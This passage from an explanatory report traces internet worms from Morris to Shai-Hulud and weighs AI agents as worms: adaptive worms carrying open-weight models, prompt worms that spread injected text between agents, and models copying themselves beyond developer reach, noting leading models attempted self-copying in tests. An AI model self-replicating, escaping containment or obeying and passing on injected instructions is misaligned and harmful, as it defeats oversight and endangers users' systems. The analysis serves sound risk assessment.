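# What the History of Internet Worms Suggests About Autonomous AI Agents as a Threat

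## What a worm is, and how an AI agent could act like one

A computer worm is a program that copies itself between computers over a network, without attaching itself to another program and without anyone operating it. Worms have troubled the internet since 1988. Some jammed networks with their own traffic, some took over machines for later use, and two, in 2017, encrypted or destroyed data around the world. Worms are the best-documented case of software that keeps attacking computers when its author does nothing or can no longer intervene. Their history has drawn new interest since 2024 because researchers have begun to build worms around large language models, the AI programs behind chatbots, which can also write code and operate a computer.

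### The Morris worm

Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year doctoral student in computer science at Cornell University, wrote the first worm to make national news. He released it on November 2, 1988, from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to hide that it came from Cornell. The internet was then a research network of about 60,000 computers at universities, laboratories and military sites.

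According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit ruling that upheld his conviction, Morris wanted to demonstrate how poor the network's security was. He designed the program to spread widely, use little computing time and escape notice. Spafford (1991), in *The Internet Worm Incident*, declined to guess at the motive. Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University who had helped fight the outbreak, was writing before the trial, when outsiders had little evidence beyond the code. That limited evidence fits the court's account. The code contained nothing that would explicitly damage a system and nothing to halt the spread, and Spafford thought it unlikely that the author had meant the worm to stay small.

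The worm had four ways into a machine. Two were errors in common programs, one that delivered mail and one that looked up information about users. The third was a convenience feature that let a user of one machine use another without a password. The fourth was password guessing, and some sites told Spafford that it broke more than half of their passwords. The worm tried several of these routes against a machine and stopped at the first that worked.

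The Morris worm's main mistake was in how it copied itself. Morris foresaw that many copies on one machine would slow it down and give the worm away, so each new copy checked whether another was already running. But an administrator could fake a "yes" and keep the worm out, so Morris programmed new copies to stay one time in seven regardless of the answer. He badly underestimated how often copies would reach the same machine. In Spafford's chronology, one computer at the University of Chicago logged more than 225 infection attempts from Cornell machines in one night. If all of them had succeeded, a perfect check would have left one copy running, and the one-in-seven rule would have added about 32 more.

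The check was faulty as well. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989), the MIT group's analysis of the program, reports that several copies arriving within seconds of each other could all get past the check, and that it often failed on a slow machine. Even a copy that lost the check made a round of password guesses before it quit. Extra copies slowed a machine, which let more copies stay. Each copy attacked other computers in its own random order, so a crowded machine probably spread the worm faster too.

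According to Spafford's figures, a machine linking a site to the network normally had fewer than ten processes waiting to run during off-hours. At the University of Utah the number reached 100 within about an hour of infection, and Princeton's main computer crashed at 68.

Morris saw what was happening and contacted a friend at Harvard, who posted an anonymous warning with instructions for stopping the worm. The clogged network delayed the message for more than a day. By then programmers at Berkeley, MIT and Purdue were already dissecting the program, and most sites had removed the worm by the evening of November 4. A federal court later sentenced Morris to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. The worm also helped prompt the US Defense Department to set up the first Computer Emergency Response Team, at Carnegie Mellon University.

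The number of machines the worm infected is still a guess. Most accounts give 6,000, or a tenth of the internet. GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the audit agency of the US Congress, traces the number to an estimate at MIT that 10 percent of its own machines had the worm. Someone reportedly applied that share to the whole network. Paul Graham, a Harvard student who knew Morris, remembered the number as a guess that there were 60,000 computers, multiplied by a guess that the worm had reached a tenth of them.

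MIT was only one site, and infection rates varied widely between sites. At one center of the research institute SRI, staff shut down more than 120 machines and found the worm on between a third and a half of them. At the University of Pennsylvania, the worm made 210 attempts in twelve hours, but none of the machines was susceptible. A Harvard researcher who queried users over the network told GAO that between 1,000 and 3,000 machines had been infected. Spafford put the share at under 5 percent, or fewer than 3,000 of 60,000 computers. These lower estimates seem more trustworthy, since at least one of them was based on asking users.

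### The terms, and the main outbreaks

A host is a computer or device on a network that a worm can infect. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make it do what it should not, like the error in the mail program. An exploit is code or a procedure that takes advantage of a vulnerability. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), treats finding a vulnerability and writing an exploit for it as separate tasks that require different skills. The distinction matters for AI because models became good at finding vulnerabilities first.

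A patch is a software update that removes a vulnerability, but it leaves any others open. On the afternoon of November 3, staff at Purdue found that the worm had returned by another route to machines whose mail program they had already patched.

A worm's payload is whatever it does to a machine besides spreading. Morris's program had none, so all the harm came from its copying. Computer experts told GAO that with slight additions it could have erased files, or stayed hidden for weeks while altering them. Other worms have payloads that add each machine to a botnet, a set of infected machines that someone controls together, typically to send spam or to launch denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it fails.

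Sources disagree about where to draw the line between a worm and a virus. In Spafford's definition, a worm runs independently and passes on a complete working version of itself, while a virus inserts itself into another program and runs only when that program does. GAO and the MIT group nevertheless both called Morris's program a virus. Years later, GAO's *Information Security* classed ILOVEYOU as both a virus and a worm. It arrived as an email attachment and, when opened, mailed itself to everyone in the recipient's address book. Halstead and Righetti count such programs as worms because the attacker does not have to break into each machine separately.

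These definitions classify a program as a worm by how it travels, whether or not it does harm. Spafford traced the name to the "tapeworm" programs in John Brunner's 1975 novel *The Shockwave Rider*. The Xerox researchers who first built programs called worms wanted them to do useful work on many computers at once.

Eight outbreaks come up often in discussions of the threat. Their host counts come from very different methods, from network traffic monitoring to press estimates, so they allow only rough comparisons of size.

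| Worm | Year | Estimated hosts | Payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris | 1988 | 1,000 to 6,000 | None; surplus copies overloaded machines |
| ILOVEYOU | 2000 | Tens of millions | Overwrote files and stole passwords |
| Code Red | 2001 | About 359,000 | Defaced web pages; denial-of-service attack |
| Slammer | 2003 | At least 75,000 | None; its traffic jammed networks |
| Conficker | 2008 | Millions | Botnet |
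| Mirai | 2016 | About 600,000 at its peak | Botnet of cameras, routers and similar devices, for denial-of-service attacks |
| WannaCry | 2017 | More than 200,000 | Encrypted files and demanded a ransom |
| NotPetya | 2017 | No agreed count; tens of thousands at least | Made data unrecoverable while posing as ransomware |

### Four threats that share the name

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop with tools. Someone gives it a goal and access to a tool such as a command line. The model issues a command, receives the result, and uses it to choose the next command, until it reaches the goal or runs out of budget. The agent is autonomous to the extent that no person approves its steps. Morris's worm was autonomous in that sense too, but Morris had written out everything it could do on a host, whereas nobody writes out an agent's steps in advance.

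People use "AI worm" and similar phrases for at least four different things, and evidence about one often has little bearing on the others.

In the first case, a person uses AI to write an ordinary worm. The model helps find a vulnerability or write the exploit, then has no further role. The released worm is a fixed program like Morris's, with no AI in it. AI changes only who is able to make one. Halstead and Righetti study this case and exclude worms that can change their own code after release, as an agent would. Their damage estimates, which run to billions of dollars a year, therefore apply to AI-assisted worm writing but not to worms that contain a model.

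An adaptive AI worm carries an AI model with it, which devises a way into each new host. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built one for *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) and released it on a closed test network, where it worked out a separate strategy for each target. It used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's control, and ran them on the machines it had captured. No AI company could therefore refuse its requests or cut it off. Like the classic worm, it spreads unattended and lives off its hosts, which is why Spafford derived the word from the tapeworm.

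David Lie, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, says in Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm that learns* that earlier worms could only follow their designer's instructions, while an AI-powered worm can learn. He also says that AI-powered worms are especially dangerous because they do not attack a single weakness. This second contrast is slightly overstated, since Morris's worm had four ways in, and Halstead and Righetti note that Conficker changed its code after release. The adaptive worm differs from both because its set of possible attacks is open-ended. Defenders in 1988 could take Morris's worm apart, find all four routes and close them. Taking apart a copy of an adaptive worm would reveal the model and its instructions, but not a complete list of the attacks it might produce on the next machine.

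That flexibility requires a much larger program. The first piece of Morris's worm to land on a new machine was 99 lines of code. An open-weight model with 27 billion parameters (the numbers set during training) takes up about 54 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and many of the cameras and routers that Mirai infected could not run it.

A prompt worm is a piece of text. It carries no model and need not break into a computer. Agents read emails, web pages and shared files as part of their work, and they do not reliably distinguish this material from instructions they should follow. Text that exploits this weakness can make an agent do something harmful and also pass the same text on to other agents. The idea dates from 2024, when a demonstration called Morris II, after the Morris worm, spread such text among AI applications, and *Prompt Infection* (2024) showed the same among agents that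 exchange messages. More recent versions work against widely used agent software. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes one that stays in files the agents keep and spreads without human action.

By Spafford's definitions this is closer to a virus, because the text does nothing until an agent reads it and doesn't always pass on a complete working version of itself. In the experiments in *AgentWorm* (2026), the text traveled up to five steps from agent to agent, and it degraded mostly because the models garbled it as they passed it on. An ordinary worm copies itself exactly, however many machines it has passed through. Like an ordinary worm, the prompt worm spreads unattended through a population of similar targets, but it doesn't control the underlying machine. It can do only what the captured agent has permission to do, which may be a lot if the agent has access to someone's mail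 and files.

Finally, an AI system might copy itself to other computers without being told to. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) separates this "rogue" case from worms that people deploy on purpose, and judges that the rogue case faces additional barriers. It also warns that these barriers are falling, because smaller open-weight models are improving quickly and a capable system might copy a smaller model instead of itself. In controlled tests, leading models have already tried to copy themselves.

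Such a system copies itself as a worm does, but it need not spread widely. A single copy running where its developer cannot reach it would already be the event people fear, whereas a worm that never got past one copy would have failed. Every outbreak in the table also began with a person who decided to release the worm, and this system would have no such person. Morris tried to hide where his program came from, and investigators found him anyway. The prospect of being caught can deter someone from deploying an adaptive worm, but if no one released the system, the only party left to deter is the developer who failed to contain it.

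An attack could look identical on the victim's machine whether an attacker directed the AI agent or the agent acted by itself. The experiments in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* are relevant to both cases, because a model needs the same skills to break into a host and start a copy of itself there whether or not someone ordered it to. Prevention differs, however, since keeping capable models away from attackers doesn't stop a model that acts by itself, and an attacker could still order a model to escape even if it was trained not to.

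## How worms got in, and who could build them

A worm has to get its code running on machines whose owners never asked for it. Morris's program relied on software errors and lax password protection. Later authors went on using both, and they also spread worms by getting people to open something or by planting the worm in software that people install on purpose.

Halstead and Righetti use a list of 17 major worms from 1998 to 2023, compiled by the researcher Tom Johansmeyer. By their descriptions, ten of the worms spread by email, six got in through a flaw that required no action by a user, and one, Nimda (2001), did both. The list includes only worms with a published damage claim above $800 million, and Halstead, Righetti and Johansmeyer all distrust those claims. It also ends before the worms of 2025 and 2026, which got in by a route that barely appears in it.

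### Clicks, open services and passwords

An email worm doesn't need a flaw in anyone's software, because the victims run the program themselves, with their own permissions. Melissa arrived in 1999 as a Word document attached to a message from someone the recipient knew. Opening the document mailed it to the first 50 people in the victim's address book, and the worm reached about 100,000 machines. ILOVEYOU used much the same trick a year later and reached perhaps 50 million.

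That meant an email worm could take little work to write. Halstead and Righetti cite an estimate that ILOVEYOU took two person-weeks and MyDoom, an email worm from 2004, took eight person-months. Better filtering seems to have ended the run of email worms. Microsoft introduced a spam filter in 2003 that was catching more than 90 percent of junk mail a year later, and Google now claims that its own filter catches over 99.9 percent. The last email worm on Johansmeyer's list is Storm Worm, from 2007. Even without filters, an email worm has to wait for people to open the message. Many never do, and once a warning is out, the rest know what to avoid.

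The worms that needed no click attacked services, which are programs that run in the background and accept connections from other machines. Code Red targeted Microsoft's web server, Slammer its database software, and Conficker and WannaCry the part of Windows that shares files. The victim's machine only had to be switched on and reachable. People who worry about AI writing exploits usually have this kind of worm in mind.

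Passwords are an old way in and still an effective one. Mirai took over cameras and routers by trying a short list of factory-set passwords that owners had never changed. NotPetya used a freely available tool to pull passwords from the memory of an infected machine, then used them to log in to other machines on the same network. This worked even on machines that had the relevant patch, because a patch doesn't stop a login with the right password.

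### Software that people trusted

NotPetya used passwords to move within a network, but it first got in through an accounting program. Its Russian authors compromised M.E.Doc, which 80 percent of Ukrainian firms used, and sent the worm to the program's customers as an update. From there it spread only within the networks where it had landed, but some of those networks extended beyond Ukraine. The shipping company Maersk, for example, ran M.E.Doc on computers in Ukraine that were connected to the rest of the company.

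Shai-Hulud, a worm that appeared in September 2025, used this route repeatedly to spread through npm, the public registry where JavaScript programmers publish packages of code for others to reuse. According to Trend Micro, a security company, the attack began with a phishing email that posed as an npm security alert and got a developer to reveal login details, which let the attackers publish under the developer's name. When another developer installed an infected package, the worm searched that person's machine for credentials. If it found any that allowed publishing, it copied itself into the packages those credentials controlled. By September 23 it had compromised more than 500 packages, according to *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency.

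A second wave began on November 21, 2025, and defenders noticed it three days later. It used more than 350 package maintainers' accounts. BeyondMachines' *Massive npm supply chain attack dubbed Shai Hulud 2 actively exploiting packages* reports counts ranging from 492 to 1,000 poisoned packages. More waves followed in 2026, including a variant called ChainDrop, which struck in August after attackers took over accounts tied to popular libraries. Trent (2026) argues in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* that such attacks went from novel to ordinary within the year.

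Reports disagree on how many packages ChainDrop poisoned. On August 5, Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, reported a little over 400. The same day, TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* gave a number three times as high. Eleven days later, Antipov (2026) reported 444 in *Червь Shai-Hulud добрался до npm*, written for the Russian site SecurityLab. The two billion installs are how often people download those packages in an ordinary month, not how often anyone downloaded a poisoned version. None of these numbers is comparable to the host counts for Slammer or WannaCry, because one poisoned package might run on a handful of computers before someone removes it, or on thousands.

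The worm has also proved hard to get rid of. In September 2026, after a 111-day lull, the security company Aikido found a Shai-Hulud payload in four new npm releases. The payload got past npm's malware scanning even though researchers had already documented it, according to Woollacott (2026), in *Is Shai-Hulud back?*. In October the worm turned up in the official package of Tensorlake, a software company. This version was more dangerous because canceling the stolen key, a normal first step in cleaning up, could set off a mechanism that destroyed files, according to Antipov (2026), in *Shai-Hulud прошёл через парадный вход. Официальный Tensorlake стал червём*.

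Shai-Hulud needs no flaw in the victim's software, so no patch would have stopped it. People who install new versions as soon as they come out are the most likely to get an infected one, even though prompt updating would have stopped most of the worms that did exploit flaws.

### Worms that followed patches

A patch fixes a flaw on the machines that install it, but it also gives attackers a way to find the flaw, because they can compare the old program with the new one and work back from the changes to the mistake. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, call the patch a roadmap to the bug. (An N-day is a flaw that the software's maker already knows about and has usually patched.) Seven of the best-known worms appeared after patches had been released for the flaws they used.

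| Worm | Target | Patch released | Worm appeared | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red | Microsoft web server | June 18, 2001 | July 12, 2001 | 24 |
| Slammer | Microsoft database software | July 24, 2002 | January 25, 2003 | 185 |
| Blaster | Windows | July 16, 2003 | August 11, 2003 | 26 |
| Witty | Firewall software from Internet Security Systems | March 18, 2004 (flaw made public) | March 19, 2004 | 1 |
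| Sasser | Windows | April 13, 2004 | April 30, 2004 | 17 |
| Conficker | Windows | October 23, 2008 | November 21, 2008 | 29 |
| WannaCry | Windows | March 14, 2017 | May 12, 2017 | 59 |

The dates of first sighting are accurate to within about a day. Witty's day count starts from the day the flaw became public, because the vendor had released a fix some days earlier.

The median gap between a patch's release and the worm's was 26 days. An owner who installed every patch within two weeks would have avoided at least six of the seven worms. Slammer appeared half a year after the patch for the flaw it used, and still infected at least 75,000 unpatched machines.

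Seven cases are too few to show a trend, and the last two gaps are longer than Sasser's. The gaps also measure when somebody chose to release a worm, which may be well after somebody could have built one. Still, they are consistent with the record for exploits in general. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant in which 16 of 25 patched flaws took attackers a month or more to exploit. Working back from a patch to an exploit was slow and needed specialists, and defenders had come to depend on that.

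Worms rarely use zero-days (flaws that have no patch when an attack first uses them). A zero-day is worth most while nobody knows about it, and a worm on a hundred thousand machines soon gets noticed. The famous exception is Stuxnet, which used several zero-days to attack Iranian nuclear centrifuges. Halstead and Righetti collected cost estimates of $3 million to $20 million for its code and exploits.

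### The argument that elite exploits are the bottleneck

Plenty of machines still run out-of-date software, so better patching can't explain why large worms became so scarce after 2008. Halstead and Righetti think one component, which they call an elite exploit, has become too hard for most people to make. An elite exploit needs no action by the user, lets the attacker run code remotely, gives administrator control or better, and works on more than 10 million systems. In their view, making one is harder than all the other steps in building a data-destroying worm combined.

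Their best evidence comes from an unplanned event, the leak of a US National Security Agency (NSA) exploit called EternalBlue. The exploit used a flaw in the way Windows shared files. The NSA had it by 2012 and used it for spying for at least five years. At some point a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers stole EternalBlue along with other NSA tools. The NSA warned Microsoft in early 2017, when about 400 million systems were open to attack, and Microsoft released a patch on March 14. On April 14 the Shadow Brokers published the tools for anyone to download. WannaCry, which the US blames on North Korea, followed four weeks later, and NotPetya came on June 27, a little over ten weeks after the leak.

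WannaCry's history fits the argument. An early version that security researchers found on February 9, 2017 had no means of spreading, which the leak later supplied. The other parts were easier to get. Halstead and Righetti note that payloads like those in the two worms now sell for about $1,000 and that the rest of the software was free.

NSA analysts took nearly a year to find the flaw behind EternalBlue and build a working exploit. The number of analysts isn't public, so Halstead and Righetti calculate the cost for one, three and five people, each paid $130,000 a year, and add 40 percent for overhead. That gives $182,000 to $910,000 in 2012 dollars, which they widen to $100,000 to $1 million. The estimate leaves out any failed attempts before the successful one, so it is probably low. Brokers who resell exploits to governments pay far more, between $1 million and $7 million for an elite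 one.

Those prices suggest that few individual hackers can make such exploits, since a large supply would make the price collapse. Halstead and Righetti also had an AI model sort a Google database of zero-days that attackers had used. They counted about four elite exploits from 2020 to 2024 and about five in 2025 alone. The makers were the US and its allies, companies that sell spyware, and one celebrated independent researcher. The count is preliminary and omits exploits that nobody has caught. The jump in 2025 is still worth watching because it came before the AI models that are good at this work.

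### Why two states used the leak and lone hackers did not

The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, making it available to everyone, not just Russia and North Korea. Halstead and Righetti's survey respondents estimated that there are 10,000 to 100,000 professional hackers working alone and about a million hobbyists. Halstead and Righetti think it very likely that somebody in those groups would launch a destructive worm if they could. None of them did, at least on a large scale, so having an elite exploit was evidently not enough.

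Halstead and Righetti accept this and give some reasons. WannaCry was full of errors even though a state's hackers wrote it, which suggests that the ordinary parts of a worm are harder to build than they look. It could have taken from three to 25 person-months, depending on how many people worked on it and for how long. EternalRocks is a possible counterexample. It appeared about a month after the leak and used seven of the stolen tools, where WannaCry used two. It had no destructive payload, and its author shut it down within weeks, after the press had noticed it. Nobody knows who wrote it or how skilled they were. If it was one person, then lone hackers could build such a worm in 2017, and something other than a lack of skill was stopping them.

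Time may be part of the answer. The patch was a month old when the tools leaked, and WannaCry gave administrators everywhere a reason to install it. Anyone starting from scratch in April had perhaps two or three months before most targets were patched. Halstead and Righetti asked their respondents whether this kind of hacker could do the rest, given the exploit and a full year. For a lone professional, their own estimate was 8 percent, the median forecaster's was 7 percent and the median expert's was zero. For a team of ten experienced hackers, the estimates were 33, 50 and 5 percent. Only four experts answered that round, so their medians are weak evidence, but the spread shows how little anyone knows about this step.

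Both worms also spread after the NSA's secret had become public and Microsoft had fixed the flaws they used. So someone writing a worm doesn't need a zero-day, only an exploit for a flaw that many people have yet to patch. This makes the hard part smaller than the estimate suggests, because the NSA's year included finding the flaw as well as exploiting it, and a patch reveals where the flaw is.

NotPetya is a weaker example than WannaCry in another respect, because it did not rely only on elite exploits. It entered through M.E.Doc, and once inside a network it could also spread using stolen passwords. The elite exploits got it onto machines that lacked the patch. It is unclear how far it would have spread using passwords alone.

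Two older worms also fit the claim poorly. By Halstead and Righetti's own classification, Sasser used an elite exploit in 2004, but its author was a lone amateur who needed about two person-months. In 2000, ILOVEYOU destroyed files on far more machines than WannaCry did, without using any exploit. Halstead and Righetti argue that security has since improved so much that matching EternalBlue would take a chain of three or four separate exploits. The claim holds up best for the period since about 2009, and for worms that cross networks unaided and destroy data on ordinary computers. Such worms have needed a competent team and an exploit that few could make.

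### What AI models can now exploit

Until early 2026, AI models were much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how abruptly that changed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had found a set of flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript, the code inside web pages, but it turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. The researchers then ran Claude Mythos Preview, a newer model that Anthropic had shared with only a small group of partners, on the same flaws. It produced 181 working exploits and came close with 29 more.

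The figure of 181 counts successful attempts, many of them on the same flaws. According to a summary of the benchmark called *Firefox 147*, Mythos Preview's rate of full success drops to 4.4 percent without the two easiest flaws. The model also attacked the JavaScript engine alone, without the protective layers around it in a real browser.

Harder tests give a similar picture, though. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports two. The first used 41 patched flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome. Mythos Preview exploited 21 of them to run its own code, while no other model managed even one in the standard setup. The second had 898 tasks, with a two-hour limit and some defenses switched off. Mythos Preview scored 157 and Opus 4.6 scored 15. Some observers had doubted that Mythos Preview was special. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities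 overhyped?*, by the research group Epoch AI, explains that some of them had judged an earlier version, and that many of the first benchmarks were too easy to separate the best models.

A worm needs more than a browser exploit, which works only after the browser visits a malicious page. The closest thing to EternalBlue in these results is an exploit for FreeBSD, an operating system that runs mostly on servers. With no help after the first request, Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD's file-sharing service and wrote an exploit that gives complete control to anyone who can reach the service over the internet. The exploit is elite in every respect except, probably, the number of machines it works on. Mythos Preview also found a number of flaws in Linux that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it could not exploit any of them, because Linux has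 several layers of defense. It did gain full control of Linux machines on which it already had an ordinary account.

The work on patches is more relevant to the table above. Xiao and colleagues gave models 18 recent Firefox fixes and asked for exploits. Mythos Preview made eight in about 12 hours, the first in just under an hour. Because Firefox's code is public, a fix becomes visible before the repaired browser reaches users. In this sample, the gap was typically 19 days. For that first flaw, an attacker with Mythos Preview could have had an exploit about 18 days before any user could install the repair. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has since moved its small updates from monthly to roughly weekly.

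Windows is a harder case, since Microsoft doesn't publish its source code and the model has to work from the finished program. Mythos Preview tried 21 flaws that Microsoft patched in January and February 2026, and built eight complete exploits for $15,700, or about $2,000 each. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 as unlikely or less likely to be exploited, and the model could trigger 13 of those. All 21 flaws let someone who already has a limited account take over the machine, so none would have let a worm in from outside.

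Even so, these results undercut the old advice about patching. Microsoft's automatic service for organizations typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90 percent of their machines, and forces a restart on day 11. That schedule would have been fast enough for every worm in the table except Witty. According to Xiao and colleagues, Mythos Preview would have had all eight Windows exploits ready before the first of those machines received the update. A real attack also requires finding targets, delivering the code and avoiding detection, they note, but a worm does some of this by itself.

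Anthropic's June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5 rates that model modestly better than Mythos Preview at developing exploits and far better than Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Opus 5, a later general-purpose model, is better than Opus 4.8 at finding flaws, but Anthropic found it substantially worse than Mythos 5 at exploiting them. Anthropic says Mythos 5.1 meets or exceeds Mythos 5 on the company's own tests. In November 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the cyber capabilities of leading models were doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend as well.

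Who could build a worm with AI depends on who has access to the models, and in what form. Carlini and colleagues describe Anthropic engineers with no formal security training who asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. Those engineers had access to the model without the restrictions placed on outsiders. Halstead and Righetti set the threshold for serious concern at the point where a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers could make an elite exploit with three months of full-time work. They judge that the world has not crossed it, because Anthropic had not publicly released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards. But they find it hard to rule out that an open-weight model as capable as Mythos Preview, with no safeguards, would cross it. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models of that level to be widely available within six to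 12 months, or between November 2026 and May 2027.

Such a model would probably also help with writing the rest of the worm, which seems to be what held people back in 2017. Halstead and Righetti point out that this work and exploit writing both draw on general coding ability, so a model that writes good exploits is likely to be good at the rest too.

### Many weak exploits in place of one strong one

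Some experts who reviewed Halstead and Righetti's study doubted that a worm needs an elite exploit, because its author could combine many weaker exploits for less common and less well-defended software. Halstead and Righetti left this idea for later research, but their figures allow a rough test of it.

EternalBlue worked on about 400 million machines. Matching that with exploits that each work on a million machines would take 400 of them, even if no two covered the same machine. But WannaCry infected only about 230,000 machines, and Slammer about 75,000. Ten of the smaller exploits, again with no overlap, would reach 10 million machines, the threshold for an elite exploit. A worm that used them and picked its targets at random would have more trouble finding vulnerable machines than WannaCry did. How much that matters depends on how fast the worm could still spread.

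Price is less of an obstacle than it was. The estimated cost of EternalBlue would buy between 50 and 500 of the Windows exploits that Mythos Preview made, at $2,000 each. These exploits work only for someone who already has access to a machine, so they cannot get a worm in, but they are useful once it is inside. A weak exploit often gives too little access to encrypt backups or move easily through a network, and one of these cheaper exploits turns that limited access into full control. Halstead and Righetti expect a modern EternalBlue to be a chain of several exploits anyway. The scarce part of the chain is now the exploit that gets in from outside, and the failures on Linux suggest that such exploits were still scarce for well-defended software in April 2026.

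An author could also get a worm in without an exploit. Shai-Hulud enters with stolen publishing credentials, and Mirai used default passwords. A worm could combine either method with other routes, as earlier worms did. The Morris worm had four routes, and Nimda spread both by email and through software flaws. A defender who fixes one flaw stops a worm that depends on it but only slows a worm that can exploit 20 others. However, the author has to make every exploit work reliably on varied machines, and a failed exploit may crash its target and reveal the worm. With an adaptive AI worm, like the one Guan and colleagues built, the model would do that work instead.

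The most likely targets for weak exploits are machines that people rarely update. Xiao and colleagues name industrial control systems, medical devices and internet-connected appliances, which often have fixed maintenance windows or depend on the manufacturer for new software. An exploit for one of these devices may stay useful for years after the patch comes out.

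## How fast worms spread

A worm built from weak exploits is a serious threat only if it spreads faster than people can stop it. Researchers estimate a worm's speed with an equation from epidemiology, and in several outbreaks they could compare the estimate with the traffic the worm sent. The equation was good enough that three researchers used it to argue that a worm could spread in minutes, a few months before one did.

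### The epidemic model

Models of this kind go back to 1927, when Kermack and McKendrick divided a population into groups by stage of infection and described how people move between them. *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) used the simplest version to explain how the Code Red worm spread in July 2001. *Bending the Curve* (2026) applies the same family of models to ransomware.

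Suppose that N hosts have the flaw a worm needs, and that the worm already has a share a of them. Early in the outbreak each infected host takes over K others per hour. Later, some of the vulnerable hosts it finds already have the worm. Only a share 1 − a are new, so its rate falls to K·(1 − a). The worm is running on N·a hosts, and together they add N·a·K·(1 − a) new ones per hour. Dividing by N gives the growth of the infected share:

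da/dt = K·a·(1 − a)

The equation assumes that every host can reach every other, that nobody patches or disconnects a machine during the outbreak, and that a host stays infected. Its solution is an S-shaped curve:

a = 1 / (1 + e^(−K·(t − T)))

Here t is the time and T is the moment when the worm has infected half of the vulnerable hosts. While a is small, 1 − a is close to 1 and the number of infected hosts grows exponentially, with a doubling time of ln 2 / K hours, or about 0.69 / K. The worm spreads fastest at T, then slows down because most of the vulnerable hosts it finds are already infected.

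For most of an outbreak, a worm has infected only a small share of the vulnerable hosts. A worm that starts on one host and at first doubles every hour in a population of 100,000 vulnerable hosts has infected only about 1,000 after ten hours. It needs nearly 17 hours to reach half of them, but only about three more to reach 90 percent.

K depends on how the worm looks for targets. Code Red and most of the other fast worms tried addresses at random. The older and still common kind of internet address is one of 2^32 possible numbers, about 4.3 billion. If N of them belong to vulnerable hosts, a random try finds one with probability N/2^32. A host that makes s tries per second therefore finds this many per second:

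K = sN / 2^32

A worm can therefore spread fast because it makes many tries per second or because it has many targets, and doubling either halves the doubling time. Staniford and colleagues checked the model by simulating a worm that made 10 tries per second among 300,000 vulnerable hosts. The simulated outbreak fitted a K of 2.6 per hour, close to the 2.5 the formula gives.

### Code Red

The first version of Code Red, in mid-July 2001, hardly spread. Every copy started its random number generator from the same value, so new copies tried the same lists of addresses as earlier ones, and the number of infected hosts grew only linearly. On July 19 a second version fixed this flaw and infected more than 359,000 hosts in under 14 hours.

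Nobody could count the infected hosts directly. Moore, Shannon and Brown's *Code-Red* estimated the number by monitoring a block of addresses with almost no computers behind them. The block made up 1/256 of all internet addresses, so a worm that picked addresses at random would make about one in 256 of its connection attempts there. Any host that repeatedly tried to connect to nonexistent machines was almost certainly infected.

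Staniford and colleagues fitted their curve to the number of infection attempts per hour that arrived at a single site and got a K of 1.8 per hour, a doubling time of 23 minutes. Moore and colleagues fitted 1.6 to their own data, for a doubling time of 26 minutes. The second version began to spread at about 10:00 UTC. Starting from one host, a K of 1.8 puts the halfway point shortly after 17:00, which agrees closely with the fitted curve's 16:54. An outbreak with these values should add 2,400 to 2,700 hosts a minute at its fastest. The observed peak was just over 2,000, though a filter cut off the best data at about that moment.

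The formula for K is less accurate. Moore and colleagues saw each infected host make roughly 11 tries a second. With 360,000 vulnerable hosts, that gives a K of 3.3 per hour, twice the fitted value. Perhaps half the tries never arrived, or many hosts were slower than the ones observed. Even for a worm that researchers watched this closely, the formula is accurate only to within about a factor of two.

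Code Red stopped spreading at midnight, as its author had programmed it to. A few machines with wrong clocks kept it alive, and on August 1 it spread again with a K of 0.7. Because the code had not changed, Staniford and colleagues inferred that fewer than 40 percent of the vulnerable hosts remained. But Moore and colleagues counted about 275,000 infected addresses by the end of that day, three-quarters of the July number. If both figures are right, patching can't account for all of the slowdown.

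### The prediction of 2002

Code Red spent most of its time infecting its first 10,000 hosts. Staniford and colleagues pointed out that a worm's author could skip this stage by listing likely targets in advance. Copies that divided the address space among themselves would also waste fewer tries on hosts that already had the worm. In a simulation with 300,000 vulnerable hosts, a worm that made 100 tries per second and used neither method reached nearly all of them in under an hour, and the equation gives 52 minutes for 99.99 percent. With both methods, the simulated worm took about 15 minutes. The researchers called it a Warhol worm, after Andy Warhol's remark that everyone would be famous for 15 minutes.

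They also described a "flash worm," which would start with a list of nearly every vulnerable server on the internet and infect them all in less than 30 seconds. At the time, no known worm had come close to either speed. *Slightly Operational* (Donelan, 2002) recommended the work to a mailing list of network operators on May 24, 2002, and the researchers presented it at a conference that August.

### Slammer

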